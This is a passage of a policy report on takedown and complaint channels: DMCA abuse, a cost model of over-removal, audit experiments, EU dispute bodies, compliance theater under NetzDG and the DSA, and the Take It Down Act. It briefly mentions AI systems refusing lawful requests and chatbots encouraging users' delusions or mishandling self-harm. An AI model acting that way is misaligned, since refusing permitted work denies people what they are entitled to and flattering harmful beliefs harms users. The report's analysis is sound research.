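Google's case against the T-shirt sellers shows the limits of what even a well-funded victim can achieve. The defendants never appeared, and in September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently barred them from sending false notices or opening Google accounts (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024). Google had originally sought damages but asked for no money when it requested a default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The judgment came almost two years after the attack on the retailer's holiday sales, and a US court order has little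 practical force against people in Vietnam who use false names.

A user whose material is removed can send a counter-notice, but almost every company that Urban and colleagues interviewed received no more than a handful a year. The companies said that users feared a lawsuit, did not know the law and did not want to reveal their address. Even when a counter-notice succeeds, the user waits ten business days or more for the material to be restored, and an election campaign or sales season can end in that time. Search engines do not have to tell a site's owner about a removal.

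YouTube is an exception. Its users contested 9.9% of removals made through the public form in 2025, or about 267,000 counter-notices, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The strike system probably explains part of the difference, because a user who might accept losing one video has a strong reason to defend a whole channel. Another company with a three-strike rule told Urban and colleagues that its users typically ignored the first two notices and contested the third. YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of counter-notices about removals from late 2023 to the person who had complained, and rejected most of the rest as incomplete or poorly explained.

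### Harm that nobody reports

Complaint counts include invalid complaints and omit victims who don't complain. In a 2022 survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, 67% of people aged 13 to 24 had recently seen potentially harmful content online, but only about one in six reported it.

Difficult forms tend to deter amateurs with valid complaints while barely slowing automated senders. The Nova Southeastern blog quotes the filmmaker Ellen Seidler, who tried to report a pirated copy of a film on Google Drive. The form did not accept the address shown in her browser, and she had to search through menus to find the right one. A professional agent can learn this once and use it for thousands of complaints, but an individual has to work it out for a single one.

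AI providers may also not hear about harm because the person harmed is often not the user. A fraudster who asks for a convincing fake invoice gets what he wanted and has no reason to complain. His victim sees the invoice but may never learn that AI produced it, or which company's AI. A woman whose classmates generate a sexual image of her may not know that it exists. When a chatbot harms its own user, for instance by encouraging a delusion, that user may be pleased with the answer and so not complain.

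The most serious failures may therefore make up a tiny share of all complaints. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that chatbots handled suicidal thoughts or self-harm badly in 4 million US conversations in 2025, or about 77,000 a week. If one in a hundred led to a complaint, the providers together would receive 770 a week. A provider that reviewed complaints in order of arrival could easily leave these waiting behind thousands of trivial ones.

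### How many reviewers a provider would need

Suppose an AI provider has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT, and receives one complaint a week for every 10,000 of them. That makes 120,000 complaints a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 10,000 hours, which would occupy 250 people for 40 hours each. If breaks, training and meetings leave each person 30 hours for reviewing, the provider needs about 333 reviewers.

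The complaint rate is an assumption, but YouTube's copyright removals offer a rough comparison. YouTube's 267,000 counter-notices in 2025 were 9.9% of removals through its public form, which implies about 2.7 million removals, or 52,000 a week. With two billion users, that would be one removal a week for every 38,000 users. These figures cover only successful copyright requests, so one complaint of any kind a week per 10,000 users is plausible. A rate ten times lower or several times higher would also be reasonable.

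If the provider received 120,000 complaints a week and rejected about 13%, the rate on YouTube's public form, some 15,000 would be invalid, including 7,400 abusive ones. At the image-search rate of 36.8%, 44,000 would need a closer look. One determined person can also change the total. Miller sent Google nearly a million requests on some 10,000 forms in six months, or about 38,000 requests a week. If the provider had to review every item separately, it would need another 80 reviewers for a sender like her.

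AI tools can write a complaint from a sentence or two of instruction. This makes complaining easier both for people who would otherwise have stayed silent and for abusive senders. It also removes the clumsy wording that once helped reviewers spot careless claims. The table is based on the assumptions that these tools raise volume tenfold and that complaints take eight minutes to check instead of five because they are longer and more polished.

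| Scenario | Complaints a week | Minutes each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint per 100,000 users | 12,000 | 5 | 25 |
| One complaint per 10,000 users | 120,000 | 5 | 250 |
| Ten times as many, written with AI | 1,200,000 | 5 | 2,500 |
| Ten times as many, and longer | 1,200,000 | 8 | 4,000 |
| The same, after software closes 80% | 240,000 | 8 | 800 |

Few providers would hire 4,000 reviewers, so most would use software to close complaints that look invalid. The danger is that the software could also close valid ones. If 96,000 of the original 120,000 complaints were valid, and AI tools doubled that number by helping more victims to write, 192,000 of the 1.2 million complaints would be valid. The valid share would fall from 80% to 16%. If the software wrongly closed only 5% of the valid complaints, providers would turn away 9,600 people with valid complaints every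 week.

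## Why providers remove lawful content or ignore complaints

A company that receives a complaint can pay someone to review the material, or it can remove it or leave it up without checking. Review is usually expensive compared with the value of a single item, so a company that minimizes its costs will often skip it. The penalty for inaction then largely determines whether the company removes too much or ignores valid complaints.

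### What each choice costs

A simple model of this decision needs five quantities:

- *v* is the probability that the complaint is valid.
- *L* is the expected penalty for leaving valid material up, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.
- *B* is what the company loses by removing an item, including lost traffic or sales and the few cents it costs to process the removal.
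- *C* is the extra cost of a wrongful removal, such as a lost customer or a dispute fee.
- *R* is the cost of a review.

Removing the item without reading it costs the company *B* + (1 − *v*)*C* on average, and leaving it up costs *vL*. If the company reviews the item accurately and removes it only when it should, the average cost is *R* + *vB*.

Suppose that one in ten notices a platform receives under the US Take It Down Act is valid, and that a typical image is worth $0.10 to the platform. The Act shields removals made in good faith, so *C* is zero. A review takes five minutes of a $24-an-hour employee's time, so *R* is $2. If leaving up a valid image carries a 1% chance of the maximum penalty of $53,088, *L* is about $531. The average cost per notice is then $0.10 for removing the image without review, $2.01 for reviewing it and $53.09 for leaving it up. Over 1,000 notices, the platform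 saves $1,910 by removing every image without review, and deletes 900 images that it had no duty to remove.

The table changes one or two of these assumptions at a time.

| Situation | Remove unread | Leave up unread | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.10 | $53.09 | $2.01 | Remove |
| Weak enforcement (*L* = $0.50) | $0.10 | $0.05 | $2.01 | Leave up |
| Wrongful removal costs $5 | $4.60 | $53.09 | $2.01 | Review |
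| Wrongful removal costs $5, weak enforcement | $4.60 | $0.05 | $2.01 | Leave up |
| The item is worth $50 | $50.00 | $53.09 | $7.00 | Review |

Reviewing a complaint costs less than removing the content unread only if *R* < (1 − *v*)(*B* + *C*), and less than doing nothing only if *R* < *v*(*L* − *B*). With the original figures, review would be the cheapest option only if a wrongful removal cost the platform more than $2.12 and the expected penalty for inaction exceeded $20.10. A mandate that raises only the penalty satisfies only the second condition.

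Providers have less reason to review complaints when more of them are valid, because each review is less likely to prevent a mistake. If 87% are valid, roughly the share that YouTube accepts through its public copyright form, review saves a provider money only if a wrongful removal costs it more than $15.28. But removing content without review also does less damage in that case, since 13 of every 100 items removed are lawful instead of 90.

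Cheap review software does not necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose an automated review costs $0.05 per complaint but wrongly rejects 1% of valid complaints. Those errors add about $0.53 per complaint in expected penalties, so removing the material without review, at $0.10, is still cheaper. A large penalty makes a company avoid any review that could miss a valid complaint.

The dollar amounts are illustrative, and the model leaves out reputation and the convictions of the people in charge. AI providers can make the same mistake when their AI systems refuse lawful requests, and *C* may be even lower for them because a refused user usually has no formal decision to appeal.

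### Tests with baseless complaints

Researchers can test whether providers remove material without reading it by complaining about plainly lawful material. In 2003 Christian Ahlert, Chris Marsden and Chester Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, long out of copyright, with one internet provider in the United States and another in Britain. They then complained to both in the name of a fictitious John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. Ahlert (2004) reports in *How Liberty was lost on the internet* that the British provider removed the text almost at once, while the American one asked detailed questions.

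The American company may not have been more careful about the text. Nas (2004) notes in *The Multatuli Project* that the company wanted a declaration of good faith, which the researchers declined to fake, and that it showed no sign of having looked at the page. Erickson and Kretschmer later wrote that the test ended in removal in nearly all cases, but only one of its two cases did.

Nas ran a larger version for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. She placed an 1871 text by the Dutch author Multatuli with ten internet providers in the Netherlands. The page gave the date and stated that the work was in the public domain. A fictitious legal adviser then wrote from a Hotmail address to claim the copyright. Seven providers took the text down, one within three hours. Another sent the complainant its customer's address, phone number and year of birth, which he had not requested.

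Two of the seven providers that removed the text first required a questionnaire about the complainant and the alleged infringement. Nas gave a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and both companies told their customer to remove the page within 48 hours. Of the three providers that left the text up, one never answered the complaint and one distrusted the Hotmail address. Of all ten companies, only XS4ALL showed that it had reached the right decision by reading the page. The customer in this test never replied to the providers, but Nas expected most real customers to reply.

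For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent flawed takedown notices to seven prominent online services after India introduced a 36-hour takedown rule. Six removed more than they needed to. One news site received a complaint about one reader comment on a campaign for a new Indian state and deleted all 15 comments under the article. A search engine's lawyers argued that the rule did not apply to search results, but the company still removed every page of three gambling-related websites, one of which published only papers on the mathematics of the games.

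The count of six may be a little high. Two of the gambling sites may have been illegal under Indian law, so removing parts of them was defensible. One search engine may also have been using another's results, in which case two of the six removals came from one decision.

The seventh company was a shopping site. Dara had complained that a brand of diapers harmed children because a wet diaper can cause a rash. The site's lawyers rejected the notice within 36 hours and threatened to sue. The model predicts this response when *B* is high, as it was here because complying would have lost the site sales. Another news site defended its own article about gambling but deleted eight readers' comments beneath it. Dara attributes the difference to the article's commercial importance. But the takedown rule did not cover the site's own articles, so the legal risk differed too.

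Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, report that Google disputes many requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask for the removal of outdated or irrelevant search results about themselves. They suggest this is because gaps in its results make its product worse. Google is less careful with copyright requests. Urban and colleagues found about 70% of the requests in their image-search sample questionable, yet Google removed 58.8% of the links. Even if it granted every sound request, about half of the links it removed came from questionable requests.

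Companies may also act on copyright owners' notices without accounting for changes in the law. Erickson and Kretschmer tracked 1,839 music parodies posted in 2012 and found that 40.8% had disappeared after four years, for copyright and other reasons. Fiala and Husovec report that the removal rate responded only to copyright owners' demands and not to changes in the legality of parody.

The original tests are old and involved few companies, but people still use the same trick. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes an attempt to remove an article that criticized a fake public relations firm. Someone copied the article to a fake website and told Google that the original was the copy.

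### The same pictures reported in two ways

The best evidence that legal risk changes a company's response comes from an experiment on X (formerly Twitter). For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made five realistic nude images of women who do not exist. They used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, for 50 posts in total.

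The researchers reported the posts from five of these accounts as copyright infringement and the posts from the other five as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibited. They filed a separate report for each post. In both kinds of report, the supposed victim wrote that she did not consent to the post and wanted X to remove it immediately.

X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement, taking 20.3 hours on average and no more than 25, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. During the three weeks that the researchers watched, it removed none of the 25 images reported as non-consensual nudity and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

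In the model, *L* was high for the copyright form and close to zero for the nudity form. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks paying damages. In 2024 no federal law required a platform to remove an intimate image of an adult, so ignoring a nudity report broke only X's own policy.

The two forms differed in other ways, though. The copyright form required a street address, a link to the original and a legal declaration, while the nudity form required official identification. The copyright message was also longer because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short one. Since X allows consensual adult content, a nudity report also raises the question of consent, which is harder to settle than whether two pictures match. A higher *R* could therefore explain some of the gap.

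The accounts were new and the posts averaged eight views each, so the result may not hold for an image spreading widely. All the pictures showed young white women, and the test covered one platform for about a month. X removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches. If it batched the nudity reports in the same way, the researchers observed about five decisions instead of 25, and the 95% interval for the success rate widens from 0–14% to 0–52%. Even then, the difference in results between the copyright and nudity forms is very hard to attribute to chance.

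X did not review the copyright claims carefully. It accepted all 25, even though the researchers had invented the complainants' names and chosen their addresses at random. X removed the pictures in response to these false claims but did not follow its own policy when the same five pictures were reported through the other channel.

Since May 2026, providers that ignore valid reports of intimate images have faced a penalty under the Take It Down Act. If the model is right, a repeat of the audit would show much faster removal through the nudity form. It should also show more wrongful removals of consensual adult images, because the Act raises *L* and leaves *C* near zero.

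### How to judge removals of hate speech

Researchers testing copyright removals can use a text that is obviously free to copy, but they rarely have such a clear case for hate speech. In 2022, Fiala and Husovec described the evidence on hate speech removal as only anecdotal. Researchers who check whether removed comments were lawful must also decide what it shows if a comment was lawful.

Suppose lawyers find that 95 of 100 comments deleted from a platform broke no law. If 80 of those 95 broke the platform's own rules against insults or slurs, only 15 count as over-removal in the sense used here, because neither the law nor the company's rules forbade them. But platforms may adopt broad rules partly to avoid penalties, in which case the law also caused some of the other 80 deletions. Testing this would require comparing the rules before and after the law. Lawyers may also disagree about a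 comment whose meaning depends on the conversation around it, and authors may have deleted some of the comments themselves.

The EU's out-of-court dispute bodies provide a partial answer for social media. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, judges platforms' decisions against their own rules, not the law. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, includes hate speech cases in which reviewers saw the content. In those cases, they disagreed with 35 of 77 removals (45%) and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up (70%).

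The same platforms made both kinds of mistake under one set of rules. These percentages do not show how often platforms err overall, because people choose which decisions to dispute. The larger number of cases about posts left up may also reflect who files disputes, since both individuals and organizations can file them.

### What counter-notices and stricter forms change

Rules about the complaint itself mainly affect *v*. Requiring a declaration of good faith or a verified identity deters some false complaints, as the American company's demand did in the Mill test. Three companies in the Dutch test used questionnaires, but only XS4ALL checked the claim and rejected it. The questionnaires made no difference at the other two because nobody verified the answers.

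Dara proposed a change that would reduce *R*. A host would ask the author of a post whether he or she was willing to defend it in court, rather than judge whether it was legal, and would remove it only if the author refused or did not reply. This would be easy to administer, but the result would depend on whether authors answer.

Most users whose material is removed do not file a counter-notice. Fiala and Husovec report that counter-notices often amount to less than 1% of removed items. Under US copyright law, a valid counter-notice lets a platform restore the material without losing its legal protection, which reduces *L* for that item. It also raises *C* a little because someone has to process it. If 1% of wrongful removals lead to a counter-notice, each counter-notice would have to cost the platform $212 to raise *C* to $2.12, the level at which review becomes worthwhile in the example.

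The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Counter-notice does not fix over-removal of online speech* (2017) criticized the European Commission for relying on counter-notice to correct wrongful removals. The low rates of use support that criticism. Nas recommended a penalty for wrongful removal, which would raise *C* directly. Nas also recommended giving customers at least three working days to respond before a provider takes anything down.

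### A laboratory test of dispute bodies

Fiala and Husovec tested whether an outside body could correct over-removal by making the provider pay for its mistakes. They had 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands play a game in pairs. One player, the provider, had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering "yes" meant taking content down, and "no" meant keeping it up. The other player, the creator, had 30 seconds to study the same maze and lost 4 tokens whenever the provider chose a takedown, even a correct one.

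Each time the provider wrongly kept content up, its risk of losing all earnings from that set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points. A wrongful takedown carried no such risk. The creator could pay 2 tokens to send a counter-notice, which had a 25% chance of reaching the provider. If it did, the provider lost 1 token unless it reversed its decision.

In the version with a dispute body, a creator whose counter-notice failed could pay 5 tokens to complain to that body, which always ruled correctly. If the creator won, the body reversed the decision and the creator received 8 tokens at the provider's expense. The table compares the last 15 rounds of each version, after the students had time to learn the game.

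| Result | No dispute body | Dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 42% | 37% |
| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of all decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Content wrongly kept up, as a share of all decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that the creator contested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |

Without the dispute body, players acting as providers learned to remove too much. Wrong decisions rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, and creators contested fewer takedowns as they learned that it seldom helped. The dispute body raised *C*, and wrongful takedowns fell significantly. But the overall drop in wrong first decisions was small enough to be due to chance, because providers also left up more content that they should have removed.

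Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from the body's own rulings. Balkinization's *Why there is no due process online* (2019) argued that a price on over-removal would lead platforms to invest in better decisions. The experiment supports this only for easy mazes, where correct first decisions rose from 61% to 74%. For difficult mazes, they stayed at about 55%. However, providers in the game could not buy more time, while a real company can hire more reviewers.

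Real dispute bodies also make mistakes, which the experiment's design excluded. The players judged mazes, and half of the "complaints" were valid. The results are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act

In the EU's system, as in the experiment, platforms cover the costs and most users pay nothing. The European Commission originally proposed making the rulings binding, but the final law only requires platforms to engage with the bodies in good faith. Disputes can concern content left up as well as content removed, so the fees raise both *C* and *L*.

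Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. Its reviewers saw the content in 2,907 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. They disagreed with 52% of removals, 63% of decisions to leave content up, and 35% of the small number of account suspensions they could review.

In the other 72% of cases, the platform did not supply the content, and the center ruled for the user by default. Counting these default rulings as reversals would raise the rate to 88%, but most of that figure would reflect missing content. The same caution applies to figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified in 2025, but 72.1% of those it gave a substantive legal review. The article's writers work for User Rights and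 for a company that sells moderation services.

Platforms dispute some of the blame for missing content. In October 2025, the center complained that YouTube had sent it nothing. YouTube replied that the center lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, Black Belt News Network reported. YouTube has since sent its first cases.

Platforms often don't change their decision after a ruling for the user. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and fewer than 7% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to reach a decision, and it does not receive consistent data on whether platforms follow its decisions.

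Appeals inside the platforms correct far more mistakes than outside dispute bodies do. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites Commission figures that users contested 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. If those figures cover two years, that is about 25 million reversals a year, compared with 24,000 disputes sent to Appeals Centre Europe. Even if every one of those disputes concerned a wrongful removal, there would be only about one for every thousand decisions that platforms reverse themselves. At an assumed fee of $100 per dispute, this adds about $0.10 to *C*, far less than the $2.12 in the example. Other dispute bodies add to the total, but one of them, User Rights, received only 8,749 cases in 2025.

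The fees could matter more if many more users brought disputes. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible cases in March 2026 as in April 2025. The fees would mostly not affect AI providers, because the dispute system covers online platforms and probably excludes a chatbot's refusal to answer in a private conversation.

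## How to tell a working complaint channel from one that changes nothing

A company may have to run a complaint channel even if it finds ignoring complaints cheaper. It can build a form, send automatic replies and publish yearly totals while treating harmful material exactly as it did before. This is compliance theater, which means meeting a duty's visible requirements without changing the conduct it was meant to change. The term applies whether or not anyone at the company planned it.

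A valid complaint can also fail because the company has too few reviewers, sincerely disagrees about what is unlawful, or has not finished building the complaint system. An outsider can't easily tell which cause applies from one failed complaint, so they need to look for a pattern across several.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Evidence against this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Under-staffing | Long delays for all complaints, but sound decisions once someone reads them | Reviewers with little to do, or quick rejections of valid complaints |
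| Honest disagreement | Disputed decisions mostly concern borderline material, and the reasons address the case | Rejection of plainly unlawful material |
| Slow rollout | Results improve from one test to the next | No improvement after many months |
| Compliance theater | Clearly valid complaints keep failing while the form and the published totals look complete | Correct decisions on clear cases, or less harmful output |

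An under-staffed complaint channel can become a sham. If a profitable company knows its queue takes months and leaves it that way for years, complainants are no better off than if nobody had meant to read their complaints.

### Edelman's account of symbolic compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave US employers little detail about how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman argued that employers responded by creating visible structures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed attention to the law while leaving managers much of their freedom over hiring and promotion.

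Personnel managers and lawyers then recommended the same structures to other employers until they became standard. Judges, who could not easily observe how a company treated its staff, began to accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment. In a 2011 study of federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and four colleagues found that this deference had grown over time. Since 1998, the Supreme Court has allowed an employer to defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care, typically through a complaint procedure, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use it.

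Edelman also studied the people who handled complaints inside companies. In 1993, she, Howard Erlanger and John Lande reported that these handlers tended to treat discrimination complaints as personality clashes or bad management. That sometimes solved the employee's problem, but it obscured the legal claim.

Edelman accepted that some of these structures did change how employers behaved, so the theory doesn't imply that every complaint channel is ineffective. It does imply that channels are more likely to exist only for show where a law is vague about results and a regulator can check the structure more easily than the conduct. China's requirement for a "convenient" complaint channel carries this risk, as did Germany's requirement for an "easily recognisable" one.

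### Facebook's complaint form under the NetzDG

The NetzDG, Germany's 2017 law on unlawful posts, required large social networks to publish complaint totals twice a year. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) compared the first reports.

| | Twitter | YouTube | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, January to June 2018 | 264,818 | 214,827 | 886 |
| Complaints, July to December 2018 | 256,462 | 250,957 | 500 |
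| Staff for these complaints | Over 50 | About 100 | About 65 |
| Complaints per staff member, first half | Up to 5,300 | About 2,100 | About 14 |

Facebook's 886 complaints covered 1,704 items, so some accounts give its total as about 1,700. Facebook had the most users of the networks but reported by far the fewest complaints by either count.

Suppose a user in Dresden saw a post calling for an arson attack on a refugee shelter. On Twitter or YouTube, the ordinary reporting tool included a box for a NetzDG complaint, and ticking it added the report to the company's count of NetzDG complaints. On Facebook, the button beside the post offered only categories from the company's own rules, such as violence or hate speech. If the user chose one, Facebook could delete the post worldwide without recording a NetzDG complaint.

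To file a complaint that counted, the user had to leave the post and find a separate link beside Facebook's legal company information. The form then warned that false statements could be punishable, but Heldt points out that this rule does not apply to statements made to a private company.

All three networks checked reported posts against their own rules first. They considered German law only if the post passed that check and the user had made a NetzDG complaint. This order lets a company train reviewers in one set of rules and remove a post everywhere at once. It is still the norm, and according to the European Commission, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms. The practice does not by itself show that a complaint channel is just for show, but it makes a count of legal complaints a poor measure of how much unlawful material users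 reported.

Facebook's low total does not fit the innocent explanations well. Its team was not short of staff, with only 14 complaints per person in six months. Complaints fell in the second half of the year, so the form was not gradually reaching more users. Disagreement over the legality of posts cannot explain why so few complaints arrived. Facebook could argue, however, that the NetzDG did not require networks to put the form inside their existing reporting tools.

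Heldt called Facebook's implementation "rather symbolic" and thought it very likely broke the law, but still concluded that Facebook had achieved the law's main aim of faster removal, since all three networks added staff and answered most complaints within 24 hours. Facebook's 24-hour figure, though, covers only the few complaints that reached its hidden form. Civil society groups interviewed by Griffin in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech* said that the reporting systems failed the communities targeted by hate speech. Their accounts are evidence of complainants' experience, but determining the law's effect on hate speech requires studies that measure it.

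In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report. The office said the report omitted complaints about unlawful posts that people had made through Facebook's ordinary reporting button, which gave the public a distorted picture. Facebook maintained that its report complied with the law. The regulator did not accept a visible structure as proof of compliance, whereas Edelman found that US courts tended to do so. But the fine was for a misleading count, not for failing to remove posts, and it equaled about 20 minutes of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

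### The Commission's case against Meta

A similar dispute arose under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings in October 2025. Meta can contest these findings before the Commission makes any decision.

According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission objected to unnecessary steps in the reporting process, excessive demands on users and "dark patterns", which are screen designs that confuse or discourage people. It also found that users who appealed a moderation decision could not give their reasons or attach evidence. Ireland's media regulator had passed dozens of user complaints to the investigators.

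Meta denied any breach. In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a spokesperson said the company had changed its reporting and appeals tools since the DSA took effect and was confident they met the law's requirements.

On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) describes the changes. Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will fill in the web address and a signed-in user's name, replace a required legal explanation with a list of common offenses, and stop urging people to consult a lawyer before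 they report. Users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files.

The number of clicks needed to file a complaint can greatly affect how many people finish. If one user in ten gave up at each click, 81% would get through two clicks, 31% would get through 11 and 12% would get through 20. Under that assumption, Meta's complaint totals would be about 2.6 to 6.7 times as high after the change, even with no increase in unlawful posts. A forecaster should expect higher totals in 2027 and not read them as a sign of worsening content.

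Meta has avoided a fine over these tools. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that, according to the Commission, closing the case does not mean it found Meta compliant with all the reporting rules. Ströbele Romero adds that what happens after someone files a report is a separate matter. Martha Dimitratou's group, Repro Uncensored, has documented more than 700 cases of suspected online censorship across Europe this year. She wants Meta to explain who will examine the new attachments and how much of that work software will do. She also wants deadlines for reversing wrongful account suspensions.

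Three days after accepting the commitments, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, objecting that users lacked adequate tools to report them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual risk assessments. If the Commission confirms that finding, the assessments will be a clearer example of theater than the long reporting form, because Meta will have produced the required document each year without adequately reducing the risk it described.

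### Take It Down forms and the FTC

Auditors can measure whether platforms remove reported images within the 48 hours set by the US Take It Down Act, but most of the public evidence so far is about complaint forms.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, checked 16 services three times between 12 May and the legal deadline of 19 May 2026. It found some way to report AI-made intimate images on every service except Apple's App Store, where a signed-in user could report an app for pornography but had no specific option for such images.

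Several of the other 15 routes were hard to find. Bluesky placed its option under "Adult content" and required an account. Instagram put a small note at the bottom of a screen, with a link to a form outside the app. TikTok and YouTube had online forms, but Indicator could not find a dedicated option inside either app. It found no link for logged-out users on five of the 16 services, including Apple, although two of those five companies promised such access from the day of the deadline. A person without an account may need the form because someone else can post her picture on a service she has never joined.

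The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has mostly sent letters and invited complaints. The FTC says it reminded 15 large companies of their duties before the deadline, and on 19 May it opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

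The FTC's template for those letters shows that its staff believe the Act covers these sites. The specific violation it names is the lack of a process for requesting removal. A site could fix that by adding a form while its tool kept producing the images. The FTC did not name the 12 sites (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*), so outsiders cannot check whether they have even added one.

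In September the FTC asked people to report any platform that had missed the 48-hour limit (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It also scheduled a December event to explain the Act to librarians. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or a penalty under the Act.

No one appears to have published a test of removals since the deadline. Repeating the 2024 experiment on X could show how a platform handles complaints, but not whether it complies with the Act, because the Act protects identifiable people and the women in the experiment's fake nudes did not exist. To measure compliance, researchers could follow requests from real victims who agree to take part, recording when each victim filed a request and when the image disappeared.

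### A checklist for auditors

The seven checks below apply to platforms and AI providers. The last column describes results that suggest a channel changes nothing, though a single bad result can have another cause.

| Item | How to check it | Result that points to theater |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to file | Count clicks and required fields, starting from the harmful item | A legal complaint takes several times as many steps as ordinary feedback |
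| Access without an account | Try to file while logged out | No route exists, although the service can harm people who do not use it |
| Acknowledgement | Record every reply and its date | No reply, or an instant receipt with nothing after it |
| Reasons given | Compare replies to very different complaints | The same template answers all of them |
| Time to decision | Record the median and the slowest tenth, then repeat months later | Many complaints never get a decision, and the later test shows no improvement |
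| Planted complaints | Send equal numbers of clearly valid and clearly invalid ones | The company rejects or ignores most of the valid ones |
| Evidence that complaints reach engineers | Try reported prompts again, and ask for dated fixes that began with complaints | The prompts still work and the company cannot identify a fix |

The last two checks deserve the most weight because a company can pass the first five with a better form, templates for common cases and staff who close complaints quickly. The first five still help explain why complaints fail. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 people who had reported nonconsensual intimate images of themselves. The interviewees described forms that forced complicated abuse into narrow categories, and inconsistent responses that often led to no meaningful action. Thirteen interviews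 cannot show how common these failures are, but they suggest which parts of a form to examine.

An auditor who plants complaints should include invalid ones about the auditor's own material, so that nobody else loses anything. For example, the auditor could send 40 valid and 40 invalid complaints to each of three companies.

| Company's practice | Valid complaints accepted | Invalid complaints accepted | Difference |
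|---|---|---|---|
| Removes almost everything unread | 36 (90%) | 34 (85%) | 5 points |
| Ignores almost everything | 2 (5%) | 1 (2.5%) | 2.5 points |
| Reads complaints | 32 (80%) | 4 (10%) | 70 points |

An auditor who planted only valid complaints would give the highest score to the company that removes almost everything unread. That company accepts valid and invalid complaints at similar rates because it barely distinguishes between them. Its problem is over-removal, while the company that ignores almost everything has a theatrical channel. With 40 complaints of each kind, chance could move the 5-point or the 70-point difference by about 15 points in either direction, which is too little to confuse the two.

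An AI provider may accept a complaint without changing its model, so a count of replies, such as CCDH's test of OpenAI's form, cannot show whether complaints change the output. An auditor could collect 60 prompts that reliably produce harmful output, report a random 30, and try all 60 again two months later. If the reported prompts stop working much more often than the others, the complaints probably led to a fix. If nearly all 60 still work, the complaints had little or no effect on the output. If many prompts stop working, but at the same rate in both groups, the cause is unclear. The provider may have released a better model for other reasons or used the complaints to fix the whole category. Dated engineering records could show which happened.

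## Whether takedown duties reduced harmful content

Few studies measure whether a takedown duty reduced harmful material. The two strongest examine Germany's NetzDG and find a modest fall in hateful posts on Twitter. The results for intimate images published without consent are worse. Google quickly removed many links from Search after receiving copyright notices, but most of the images stayed online for weeks.

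### German and Austrian tweets compared

*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compares tweets from Germany with tweets from Austria, where people write the same language but Germany's takedown law did not apply. The comparison was needed because hateful tweets could also have become rarer in Germany after January 2018 if people were arguing less about refugees. The study used about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion, posted between July 2016 and June 2019 by 1,337 followers of far-right parties. Of these users, 602 lived in Germany and the rest lived in Austria or elsewhere.

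Perspective, a Google tool, scored each tweet from 0 to 1 for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), severe toxicity, threats, attacks on someone's identity, profanity and insults. The researchers then subtracted the change outside Germany from the change in Germany, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows this calculation for three of the average scores.

| Measure | Germany, before and after | Comparison group, before and after | Difference between the changes |
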